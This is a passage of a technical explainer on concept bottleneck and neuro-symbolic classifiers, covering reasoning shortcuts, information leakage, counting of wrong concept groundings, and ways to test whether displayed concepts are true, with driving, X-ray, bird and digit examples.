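# Misleading concept explanations and failed human interventions in models with wrongly grounded concepts

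## Models that predict through named concepts, and two ways the names can mislead

Concept-based models are machine-learning classifiers that work in two steps. A neural network first converts the raw input, such as the pixels of an image, into values for a short list of concepts, which are named, human-readable properties such as "pedestrian present" or "bone spur present". A second component then computes the answer from those values. An ordinary neural network has no such list, so a radiologist who doubts its grading of a knee X-ray cannot check whether it missed a bone spur, or correct it if it did. A concept-based model is meant to allow both, but this works only if each concept represents what its name describes. Training does not guarantee this. A model's answers can pass every test even when its concepts represent the wrong things, or when their values carry information that their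 names do not describe.

### A dashcam model in two parts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a simplified driving task taken from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images with labels for what the vehicle may do. The model has three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian) and must obey the rule that the car must stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present, and may go otherwise.

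Write *x* for the image and *y* for the label, here "stop" or "go". The concept extractor *g* maps the image to concept values, and the task predictor *f* maps those values to the label, so that

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

In this basic form, *f* never receives the image. Everything the label depends on has to pass through the concept values, which is why the concept layer is called a "bottleneck".

Suppose the extractor outputs probabilities of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light for an image. If the task predictor treats the concepts as independent, the probability that neither reason to stop (a red light or a pedestrian) is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. A probabilistic rule-based predictor gets the same number by summing the probabilities of all concept combinations for which the rule yields "stop".

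### Learned predictors and given rules

Two families of models share this anatomy. They differ in where the task predictor comes from and in what the training data contain.

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM) the task predictor is learned, often as a simple weighted sum, and the training data usually carry concept labels as well as final labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried the design on two tasks: grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays through ten clinical concepts, and telling apart 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs through 112 visual attributes. They compared three ways of training:

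- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to the true concept values. In use, *f* nevertheless receives the predicted values.
- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the values that *g* outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. The weight λ sets how much the concepts count. As it approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network, and very large values bring it back to sequential training.

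On the bird data, joint training had the lowest label error of the three methods, 19.9%, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network had an error of 17.5%. Concept error stayed near 3% under all three methods, so joint training looks no worse than the other two by these figures. But it lets label performance reshape the concepts, which can then drift from their intended meanings, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025). Independent training keeps the meanings closest to the human ones but does not train *f* to handle the extractor's mistakes. The same paper treats sequential training as a compromise.

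A neuro-symbolic predictor also has a learned concept extractor, but people write its rules in advance as logical formulas. Some versions apply the rules as a fixed final layer, while others penalise the network during training whenever its concepts and labels break the rules. Concept labels are expensive, so developers usually train these models on final labels alone. In the driving task, a training image would have the label "stop" but no label for the reason.

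The two families therefore differ in grounding, the link between a concept's name and whatever in the input activates the concept. Concept labels ground a CBM's concepts directly. In a neuro-symbolic predictor trained on task labels alone, "pedestrian" is a variable in a formula, and training constrains its meaning only by requiring the formula to produce the correct label. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) treats both families as pairs of functions, one for the concepts and one for the inference, and most of what can go wrong can be described in those terms.

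### An explanation to read and a value to correct

Users are supposed to be able to read the concepts as an explanation and correct them when they are wrong. For example, a user can read that the car stopped because "red light" was on. To correct a concept, the user makes an intervention, which replaces the predicted value by hand and recomputes the label by running *f* on the edited values instead of *g*(*x*). If the model mistakes a smudge on the X-ray for a bone spur, the radiologist switches "bone spur" off and gets a new grade. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that interventions can also supply knowledge the model could not have extracted, such as a finding the radiologist knows from an earlier examination.

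Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a number inside the model and nothing in the patient or on the road. They also say that its usefulness depends on the predicted concepts agreeing with the true ones. This agreement matters too when people read the concepts as an explanation. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes the appeal of being able to read and correct concepts in similar terms, and adds that evidence on whether people benefit remains limited.

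How much information an intervention removes depends on whether the task predictor receives soft or hard concept values. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) distinguishes soft values, which are the extractor's probabilities between 0 and 1, from hard values, which are only 0 or 1. With soft values, *f* can respond differently to 0.80 and 0.85, although a person would read both as "present". An intervention that sets the value to 1 removes that difference.

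### When the concept stands for the wrong thing

Under the driving rule, either a red light or a pedestrian is enough to stop the car. An extractor that swaps the two concepts, switching "red light" on for pedestrians and "pedestrian" on for red lights, therefore still gets every action right. So does an extractor that merges them, switching "red light" on for either and leaving "pedestrian" permanently off.

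| Scene | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts | Action in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | none | go |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | red light | stop |

Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the model predicts labels accurately, and in line with the rules, by grounding its concepts incorrectly. The car correctly stops for a pedestrian, but the explanation on the screen is a red light that does not exist. A person who checked the swapped model only on scenes with both hazards or neither would find nothing wrong with its concepts.

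The table already covers every combination of the two hazards, so more driving data of the same kind would not help. The rule has no error and the labels have no noise. The training objective gives the correct extractor and the two faulty ones the same score. Before training, one can count how many such wrong groundings a task allows.

Trained models can learn concepts this poor. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) reports results on the full BDD-OIA task, which has 21 concepts and four possible actions. A rule-based predictor trained without concept labels reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections, here out of 100) of 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. A comparison model trained with concept labels scored 70.8 and 62.1, so the model with the worse concepts would have looked better on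 action scores alone. A low concept score can also come from ordinary recognition errors, but for some actions the rule-based model mapped all the true concept combinations onto a single predicted one, which looks much more like a shortcut than scattered mistakes.

CBMs can also ground their concepts wrongly. Concept labels make this less likely, but some CBMs have few labels or none, and others get theirs from large pretrained models that can mislabel. If the task predictor is learned too, the model can learn wrong concepts and wrong inference together. Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of handwritten digits, where the model must say whether the sum is odd. If the training pairs never put an even digit before an odd one, the model can reduce each digit to its parity, 0 or 1, and subtract the second from the first. It then answers every training pair correctly without having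 learned digits or addition, but it gives −1 when an even digit comes before an odd one.

### When the score carries more than the concept

A concept with the right name can still mislead through leakage, which is information in the concept's score about the label or other concepts that the true concept value does not contain. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so the true values of "fur" and "tail" cannot separate them. A soft model can still separate them by scoring "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, while correctly marking both concepts as present in every picture.

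The same thing could happen in a driving model with a learned task predictor if its designers left "pedestrian" off the list of concepts. The concept set would then be incomplete, meaning that it does not suffice to determine the label. Suppose that on roads without a red light, the "red light" score is 0.02 when the road is empty and 0.12 when someone is crossing. Anyone reading either score would correctly conclude that there is no red light. The task predictor can learn to stop the car whenever the score is above 0.07, so the car stops for pedestrians. But the explanation gives no reason for stopping, and if a user correctly sets the score to 0 because there is no red light, the model's decision becomes wrong and the car drives on while someone is crossing.

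The training objective allows this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the objective requires each score to contain all the information about its concept, but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a concept's internal representation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss.

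Joint training rewards the extractor for using the concept score to carry information beyond the concept. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained arthritis models with a single concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. The joint model had lower error on the grade for all ten concepts. For the first concept, its error was 0.49, against 0.62 with the true value. A faithful estimate of a concept should not predict the grade better than the concept's true value, so the score must have carried other information.

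Leakage can still occur under sequential training, even though the incentive for it is gone. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an extractor for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits from which they had removed every four and five. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so it could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A task predictor trained afterwards on the soft scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute this to soft scores reflecting how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept, which preserves part of the layout of the data, since some digits look more like a four than others do. This result weakens the case for sequential training as a compromise.

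Researchers disagree about how bad leakage is. Havasi and colleagues hold that a supervisor can never be sure whether a score reflects the concept or encodes something else. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, that a model confined to them loses accuracy, and that suitable training can keep interventions working despite some leakage. Benign leakage may be acceptable to a user who needs accurate answers that respond properly to corrections, but it does not help one who needs the displayed concepts to be the whole reason for the answer. Even a leak-free model, however, cannot fully explain the right answer if its concept set is incomplete.

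### Two faults that label accuracy cannot reveal

Either fault can occur alone. The digit task contains a shortcut without leakage. A model given the correct rule for odd sums can label every odd digit 1 and every even digit 0 and still answer perfectly. Labeling a seven as a one is wrong, but the label depends only on the true digit, so it contains no information beyond that digit. The images without fours and fives are an example of leakage without a shortcut. "Not a four" is true of every image, but the score behind it still helps to predict something else.

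In other cases, the two faults are harder to separate. A "red light" concept that responds to pedestrians carries information about pedestrians, so a measure that compares the score with the named concept will indicate leakage even though the underlying fault is wrong grounding. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) formulates leakage separately, as a failure to keep a concept's content apart from extraneous factors, but argues that alignment between learned and human concepts entails the absence of leakage. By this argument, a leaky concept is also misaligned. Distinguishing the faults is still useful in practice because they call for different evidence. Comparing the displayed concepts with the truth can expose the false red light, but it would not reveal the leakage in the example of the fours and fives.

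Label accuracy exposes neither. A reasoning shortcut leaves it unchanged by definition, and leakage tends to raise it.

The checks therefore begin with whether the task's rules and data determine what the concepts mean. They then cover whether the displayed concepts are true and what other information their scores carry. Interventions come next because they test both faults in practice. New inputs and new rules come last because they can cause a wrong grounding that did no harm in testing to start changing the answers.

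## Checking whether the task fixes what the concepts mean

Developers can check before training whether a task allows reasoning shortcuts. They need the rules, the concepts, and a list of the concept combinations that occur in the training data. From these they can count the wrong groundings that would still produce every training label correctly. Perfect label accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are right unless this count is zero. In that case, it implies correct concepts under certain conditions, which matter in practice.

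### Counting the groundings that fit

The count leaves out pixels and represents a trained extractor as a map from the concepts in the scene to the concepts the model reports. Here *c* is the true combination of concepts, such as "red light, no pedestrian", and α(*c*) is the combination the model reports when *c* is true. Researchers call α a concept remapping. A correctly grounded model has the identity remapping, α(*c*) = *c*. For the extractor that swaps the two hazards, α sends "red light only" to "pedestrian only" and vice versa.

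A remapping fits the task if the rules give the reported combination the same label as the true one, for every combination in the training data. With *f* for the rules and *S* for the set of combinations in the training data, the count is

number of shortcuts = (number of remappings α with *f*(α(*c*)) = *f*(*c*) for every *c* in *S*) − 1.

The 1 stands for the identity, which always fits. Marconato and colleagues derived this count in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The count assumes that the image determines which concepts are true and that the concepts determine the label, so it does not apply to an incomplete concept set. It also covers only extractors that output a single definite combination of concepts for each true combination.

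The driving task with two concepts has four combinations: neither hazard, red light only, pedestrian only, and both. A remapping can send each combination to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. When neither hazard is present, the label is "go", so a remapping that fits the labels must send "neither" to itself. In the other three cases the label is "stop", so the remapping can send each one to any of the three combinations with a hazard. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that fit the labels. One is the correct mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts, including the swapped and merged extractors.

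*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives the general formula for the number of remappings that fit training data containing every combination. Each label that follows from *n* combinations contributes a factor of *n*ⁿ, and these factors are multiplied together. Shortcuts are therefore absent only if each label follows from exactly one combination, which is rare. In the paper's test task, the label records whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. Each of the two labels follows from four combinations, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings fit.

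### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The formula depends on which combinations appear in the training data but not on how often they appear, so adding more images of the same four scenes does not change the count.

Marconato and colleagues state this as a non-identifiability result in their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. If the extractor can represent any function from images to concepts, and the rules assign the same label to two different concept combinations, then training on labels does not determine the extractor, even with correct rules and unlimited noiseless data.

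The proof has two steps. First, maximum-likelihood training maximizes the probability of the observed labels, and a model reaches that maximum exactly when its label predictions match the true ones on essentially every input. Second, a model can reach the maximum with an imperfect extractor. For example, if "pedestrian only" and "red light only" have the same label, a perfect extractor can be altered to report "red light only" for every image of a lone pedestrian without changing any label. Since at least two extractors reach the maximum, we cannot tell which one a model has learned from the fact that it reached the maximum.

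The concepts can be very wrong. The survey cites a theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024) showing that, when the rules are loose in this way, some extractor has zero label loss while its concept loss grows without limit.

### Four causes of a high count

The count depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the training objective, and the flexibility of the extractor. Changing any one of them can add or remove shortcuts. The table shows three versions of the driving task. Each cell gives the number of reports that would fit the labels for that scene, and multiplying the cells in a column gives the number of remappings that fit.

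| True scene | All scenes in training | No pedestrian-only scenes | Extra label for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red light only | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Remappings that fit | 27 | 36 | 4 |
| Shortcuts | 26 | 35 | 3 |

Rules cause shortcuts when they give many combinations the same label. The survey compares two rules for a pair of yes-or-no concepts. Under *y* = 2*c*₁ + *c*₂, each of the four combinations has its own label, so no shortcut exists. Under "*c*₁ or *c*₂", three combinations share a label, as in the driving task. A second task can make the rules stricter. If the model must also predict a label that the rules set equal to "pedestrian", only three shortcuts remain. In all three, the model gets the pedestrian concept right but may still misreport the red light whenever a pedestrian is present. This extra label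 amounts to a concept label for pedestrians, so it requires extra annotation.

Coverage matters because training does not constrain what the model outputs for a combination missing from the training data. If pedestrians appear only at red lights, the model can output anything for a pedestrian without a red light, and the number of shortcuts rises to 35. In nine of these, the output is "neither", so the car would drive on when it first encounters such a pedestrian.

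Gaps in coverage can also create shortcuts in tasks that otherwise have none. In an example from the survey, a model learns to add handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could get both right while reading the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. The first sum allows 10 readings and the second allows 6, so 60 combined readings fit, and 59 of them are wrong. More examples of these two sums would not rule out any of the wrong readings, but adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out all of them. The first new sum forces the 5 to be read as a 5, which fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2.

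The training objective determines which remappings are optimal. The basic count assumes that the objective depends only on the task labels. Developers can add a reconstruction term, which penalises the model if a second network cannot rebuild the input from the concepts. A remapping that merges two different scenes is then no longer optimal. This leaves 3! × 1! = 6 remappings in the driving task, five of which are shortcuts, including the swap. In the three-bit task, the number of optimal remappings falls from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. Training on concept labels also changes the objective, because it directly penalises the model for reporting a wrong concept.

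The extractor's flexibility determines which remappings are possible. A network that receives the whole image can represent all 256. If one detector receives only the part of the image with the traffic light and another receives only the part where a pedestrian might be, each can be correct, inverted, always on or always off, which makes 16 remappings. Both detectors must stay off when there is no hazard, so neither can be inverted or always on. Each hazard on its own must stop the car, so neither detector can be always off. Only the correct pair remains, so the task has no shortcuts with this extractor.

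In a street scene, the light and the pedestrian appear in the same image, so a "pedestrian" network that receives the whole image can respond to the light. Marconato and colleagues note that separating the objects requires hand-drawn bounding boxes, which are seldom available, or the output of an object detector, whose errors then affect training. Someone must also decide which region belongs to which concept, which is much of what the concept extractor was supposed to learn.

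### XOR and addition of two digits

Some rules remain ambiguous even with separate detectors. For example, suppose the same detector reads two handwritten digits one at a time, each 0 or 1. In the XOR task, the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A detector that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets all labels right, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they match. In the addition task, only the correct reading fits the labels. The swapped detector would turn 0 + 0 into 2.

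Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, expressed this contrast as a condition for tasks in which one detector reads *k* separate inputs. For any two different values *a* and *b*, the rules must give one label when every input is *a* and a different label when every input is *b*. XOR violates the condition because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the label 0. Addition satisfies it for all digits, since *a* + *a* never equals *b* + *b*.

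Checking only these repeated combinations is enough because a detector that sometimes mistakes *a* for *b* will occasionally do so on every input of an example at once. It then turns (*a*, *a*) into (*b*, *b*), which raises the training loss if the two labels differ. The argument requires training examples with repeated values. The model trained only on 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 had no such examples, and it had 59 shortcuts even though its rule was addition.

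The condition also limits the concept error to the order of the label error to the power 1/*k* as the label error approaches zero. For two digits this is the square root, so a label error of 1% allows a concept error on the order of 10%. The bound is this loose because a detector makes the same mistake twice in one example much less often than once. If the rules violate the condition, every concept can be wrong even when the label error is zero.

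### Computing the count for larger tasks

With *k* yes-or-no concepts, there are 2ᵏ combinations, and a remapping can send each one to any of the 2ᵏ. Three concepts already allow 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, remappings, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible as *k* grows.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces a program called countrss that avoids the enumeration. The program represents a remapping as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each reported value. A 1 in the row "red light" and the column "pedestrian" means that the model reports red lights as pedestrians. The program then builds a logical formula that is true of a grid exactly when the remapping gives the right label for every combination in the training data. The number of solutions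 to the formula is the number of remappings that fit the data.

Computer scientists call this problem model counting, and good solvers exist for it. For harder tasks, countrss uses an approximate solver, ApproxMC, whose estimate falls within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability.

To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes that the extractor processes each part of the input separately. According to the survey, the formulas would otherwise be orders of magnitude too large for current solvers. An extractor that sees the whole image can use remappings that the formula leaves out, so a result of zero does not rule out remappings for that extractor.

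Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask the simpler question of whether any shortcut exists. They use answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to listing all solutions of a set of constraints, to check whether the intended mapping is the only one that satisfies the rules. In one example with four digits, 0 to 3, the first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both constraints.

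Takemura and colleagues also examine a quick test, which looks for two concept values that can trade places without breaking a rule. Such a pair proves that a shortcut exists, but the test can miss shortcuts that rotate three or more values at once, so finding no pair does not rule shortcuts out. They prove that deciding whether a task fixes what its concepts mean is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every task. A developer may therefore get a definite answer for a small rule set but not for a large one in reasonable time.

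### When the model learns its rules as well

Because a CBM learns its task predictor, it has more ways to reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. In their 2025 paper on identifiability, Bortolotti and colleagues extend the count to pairs of a remapping α and a learned predictor *h*. A pair fits the training data if *h*(α(*c*)) = *f*(*c*) for every concept combination *c* in that data. A pair that fits but has the wrong meaning is called a joint reasoning shortcut.

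More than one pair now counts as correct. Without concept labels, the learned concepts have no names, so a model may store the pedestrian in the first position or use 1 for "absent". This is harmless if *h* reverses the change. The driving task with two concepts has eight such variants. If *h* can be any table that assigns "stop" or "go" to the four reports, 216 pairs fit the task. Subtracting the eight harmless ones leaves 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 when the rule is given.

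The concepts, the predictor, or both can be wrong. Complete concept labels rule out wrong concepts but not a wrong predictor. For example, if red lights and pedestrians always appeared together in training, a predictor could rely on either one alone, whatever the true rule is.

The counts differ much more for larger tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues used an adapted version of countrss on small versions of the task in which the model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd. One version had 63 shortcuts when the rule was given and about 111,000 when it was learned. The largest version had about 262,000 when the rule was given and about 5 × 10²⁰ when it was learned.

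These figures overstate the difference because many of the pairs have predictors that differ only on concept combinations the extractor never reports. Counting pairs that differ only in this way as one reduces the 111,000 to about 127 and the 5 × 10²⁰ to about 4.2 million. But these combinations still matter in a model that people are meant to correct, because a person who enters one gets a label that the training data did nothing to determine.

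The guarantees are also weaker when the rules are unknown. Wang and colleagues extend their condition to this case by requiring that no candidate rule could hide a confusion between two values, but they show that this is necessary but not sufficient. To prove that the concepts are learnable, they must also assume that the detector already recognises each value correctly with at least some fixed probability.

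### What follows from zero, and from more than zero

The count covers only extractors that assign one combination to each scene, but an extractor can also divide its probability between several. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a count of zero excludes these mixed shortcuts too, provided that dividing probability between combinations with different labels never makes the task predictor's top label more probable. Probabilistic rule-based predictors meet this condition, but CBMs in general need not. When the count is zero and the condition holds, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the intended concepts, apart from harmless renaming where the rules are learned. In line with this, their unsupervised CBM learned the digits almost perfectly from addition, which has no shortcuts, and failed to learn them from odd and even sums.

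A count above zero means that a shortcut is possible, but training won't necessarily end in one. Marconato and colleagues make this point in the survey, while noting many cases in the literature where ordinary training did produce shortcuts.

The count also doesn't give the probability that a trained model is wrong. In the driving task, 26 of the 27 fitting remappings are wrong, but this doesn't mean a trained model has a 96% chance of being wrong, because training does not pick among them at random. Bortolotti and colleagues found in their experiments that models tended towards remappings that merge many concept values into a few, and they attribute this to a bias towards simple solutions. So a task with only a few shortcuts can still be risky if one of them is simpler than the correct mapping. The count also gives equal weight to a remapping that misreports one rare scene and one that swaps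 two hazards everywhere.

Finally, the result depends on knowing which combinations of concepts the training data contain. Developers who have no concept labels have to estimate this, and a mistake can make a risky task look safe. With separate detectors for the light and the pedestrian, the driving task has no shortcuts if every combination occurs in training. But if pedestrian-only scenes are missing, the task allows one shortcut, in which the pedestrian detector never switches on.

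## Checking whether the displayed concepts are true

After training, the most direct check is to compare the concepts a model displays with what the images contain. This requires test images that people have labelled with the true value of each concept. Unlike the count of shortcuts, this comparison can show that a particular model has learned a wrong grounding. Bogani and colleagues also found some signs that wrong concepts can reduce users' trust in a model. But a good score on this check can mislead if the test images leave out the scenes where the grounding fails, or if their labels are wrong.

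### Scores for a single concept

Concept accuracy, the share of images on which the displayed value is correct, works badly for rare concepts. If pedestrians appear in 2% of frames, a detector that never fires is 98% accurate. Its recall, the share of pedestrian frames in which it reports a pedestrian, is zero. Precision captures the opposite error, as the share of "pedestrian" reports that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

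F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector needs both to score well. One that always fires has perfect recall, but its precision is 2% and its F1 about 4%.

Real driving data can be even more lopsided. BDD-OIA contains almost 23,000 dashcam images, but Marconato and colleagues list a count of only 163 for the concept "person".

Averaging over concepts can hide the same failure. If a model detects 20 concepts perfectly but never detects a pedestrian, its average F1 over the 21 concepts is still 95%. Anyone who relies on a particular concept therefore needs the score for that concept.

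### How many labelled examples are enough

Suppose a detector makes no errors on 300 labelled cases. If its true error rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, if a detector makes no errors on *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/*n*.

Recall depends only on the images that contain the concept. If 2% of frames show a pedestrian, a random sample of 300 would include about six such frames. Detecting all six is compatible with a detector that misses up to 39% of pedestrians. Finding 300 pedestrian frames by random sampling would require checking about 15,000, so it takes less work to search for pedestrians deliberately and estimate false alarms on a separate sample of empty roads.

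The limit also applies to one concept at a time. With 21 concepts, each limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 21 limits of 1% hold at once, an evaluator needs about 600 clean cases per concept.

This arithmetic assumes independent cases drawn from the conditions in which the model will be used. Three hundred consecutive frames from one drive are closer to a single case. The test set also needs scenes with a pedestrian but no red light, and the reverse, even if such scenes are uncommon, because scenes with both hazards or neither cannot reveal swapped concepts.

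### Confusion matrices and concept collapse

A score per concept shows that a detector is wrong but not what it responds to. For that, one needs a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each reported one. Suppose 1,000 test frames contain 600 with neither hazard, 300 with only a red light, 80 with only a pedestrian and 20 with both. The merged extractor, which reports every hazard as a red light, produces this matrix:

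| True scene | Reported: neither | Reported: red light only | Reported: pedestrian only | Reported: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Every action is still correct, and concept accuracy is 92% for "red light" and 90% for "pedestrian". The matrix clearly shows that the concept errors are systematic, because every scene with a hazard falls into one column, whereas random errors would scatter across the row. From the accuracy figures alone, they may look like ordinary recognition errors.

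The benchmark suite rsbench, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024 together with the counting program countrss, condenses this pattern into a number called concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − *p*/*m*.

Here *m* is the number of different combinations that occur in the true or predicted concepts, and *p* is the number that the model predicts at least once. The merged extractor predicts two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5.

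High collapse is a warning sign, but a model with low collapse can still have wrong concepts. The extractor that swaps the two hazards outputs all four combinations, so its collapse is zero, even though both of its concepts are wrong on 380 of the 1,000 frames. The measure also does not account for how often each combination appears. If the merged extractor output "pedestrian only" on a single frame by accident, its collapse would drop from 0.5 to 0.25.

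The full matrix is unmanageable for larger models, since 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. Marconato and colleagues drew a separate matrix for the concepts behind each driving action, and rsbench can calculate collapse in the same way.

### What trained models showed

In the BDD-OIA experiment of 2023, where a rule-based predictor did far better on actions than on concepts, Marconato and colleagues also trained other versions of it, including some with concept labels. The predictor was DeepProbLog, which applies its rules as a fixed final layer. They averaged F1 scores on the test set over ten training runs:

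| What the model was trained on | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Even the extractor in the last row, which was trained directly on the concepts, scored only about 60, so a perfect score is not a realistic standard for this task. The missing concept labels can explain roughly 21 points of the shortfall in the first row. The rest affects all four versions and presumably comes from hard images and faulty labels. In simpler digit tasks, Marconato and colleagues took a concept F1 below about 95% as a typical sign of a shortcut, but by that threshold every model in the table would appear to have one.

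Training runs differed much more in their concepts than in their actions. When models were trained with action labels alone, the standard deviation across runs was 0.1 points for actions and 6.2 points for concepts. A concept test on one trained copy is therefore weak evidence about another copy trained with the same code and data, even when both have the same label accuracy.

In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on three rsbench tasks. In the first, the model adds two handwritten digits after training only on pairs that are both even or both odd. In the second, it decides whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. The third uses computer-generated driving scenes. Logic Tensor Networks, the other rule-based method, penalise broken rules during training. The CBMs received concept labels for a small part of the data, such as 100 examples covering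 four of the ten digits.

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Digit sums | CBM | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Shape patterns | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Shape patterns | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Shape patterns | CBM | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
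| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Driving scenes | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Driving scenes | CBM | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The CBM had the best concepts on all three tasks but the lowest label scores on two of them. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low scores to a task predictor too simple for those two tasks.

The benchmark also produced real cases of wrong concepts with almost no collapse. On a task with four handwritten bits, where the label is whether the number of ones is odd, DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels right but only 51% of the bits, with a collapse of 0.01. On a task with two equations and eight digits, it got 80% of the labels right but only 11% of the digits, about the same as guessing, again with a collapse of 0.01.

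Newer designs that take their concept labels from pretrained models can still predict the final labels well while detecting concepts poorly. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared three of these designs with an ordinary CBM that used human concept labels. They scored concepts by AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. AUC requires no threshold and does not reward a detector for a concept's rarity. On computer-generated pictures of coloured objects, a design called the label-free CBM had a label F1 of 0.96 but a concept AUC of 0.31, while the ordinary CBM scored 0.99 on both. On bird photographs, the label-free CBM had a label F1 of 0.68 and a concept AUC of 0.25, compared with 0.69 and 0.91 for the ordinary CBM.

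The low values are strange because random scores would have an AUC of 0.5. Taken literally, an average of 0.25 means the concept scores tend to be higher when the concept is absent than when it is present. The large difference from the ordinary CBM is easier to interpret than the absolute level.

### Correct values read from the wrong part of the image

A concept can pass all of these tests and still depend on the wrong evidence. If birds with striped wings usually have a certain head shape, a model can report "striped wings" from the head and be right most of the time. The user then reads a statement about the wing that is based on the head, and the statement will be wrong for a bird that breaks the pattern.

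One way to look for this is with attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a score, usually by calculating how the score would change if the pixels changed. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for CBMs trained on CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues also used. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg color", none of three attribution methods highlighted the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, on images where the models had predicted the concepts correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar results with another method. Its maps often highlighted the bird's eye regardless of the concept, and concepts with similar scores often had similar maps.

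Maps are weak evidence on their own. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods may be poorly suited to concept models. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) also points out that each map covers only one image and one model. A few striking examples therefore don't show how common the problem is.

Changing the image and measuring the concept score again gives firmer evidence. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, did this in three ways:

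- They searched for the change outside the concept's region that moved its score the most.
- They compared real images that shared the concept's true value but differed in other ways.
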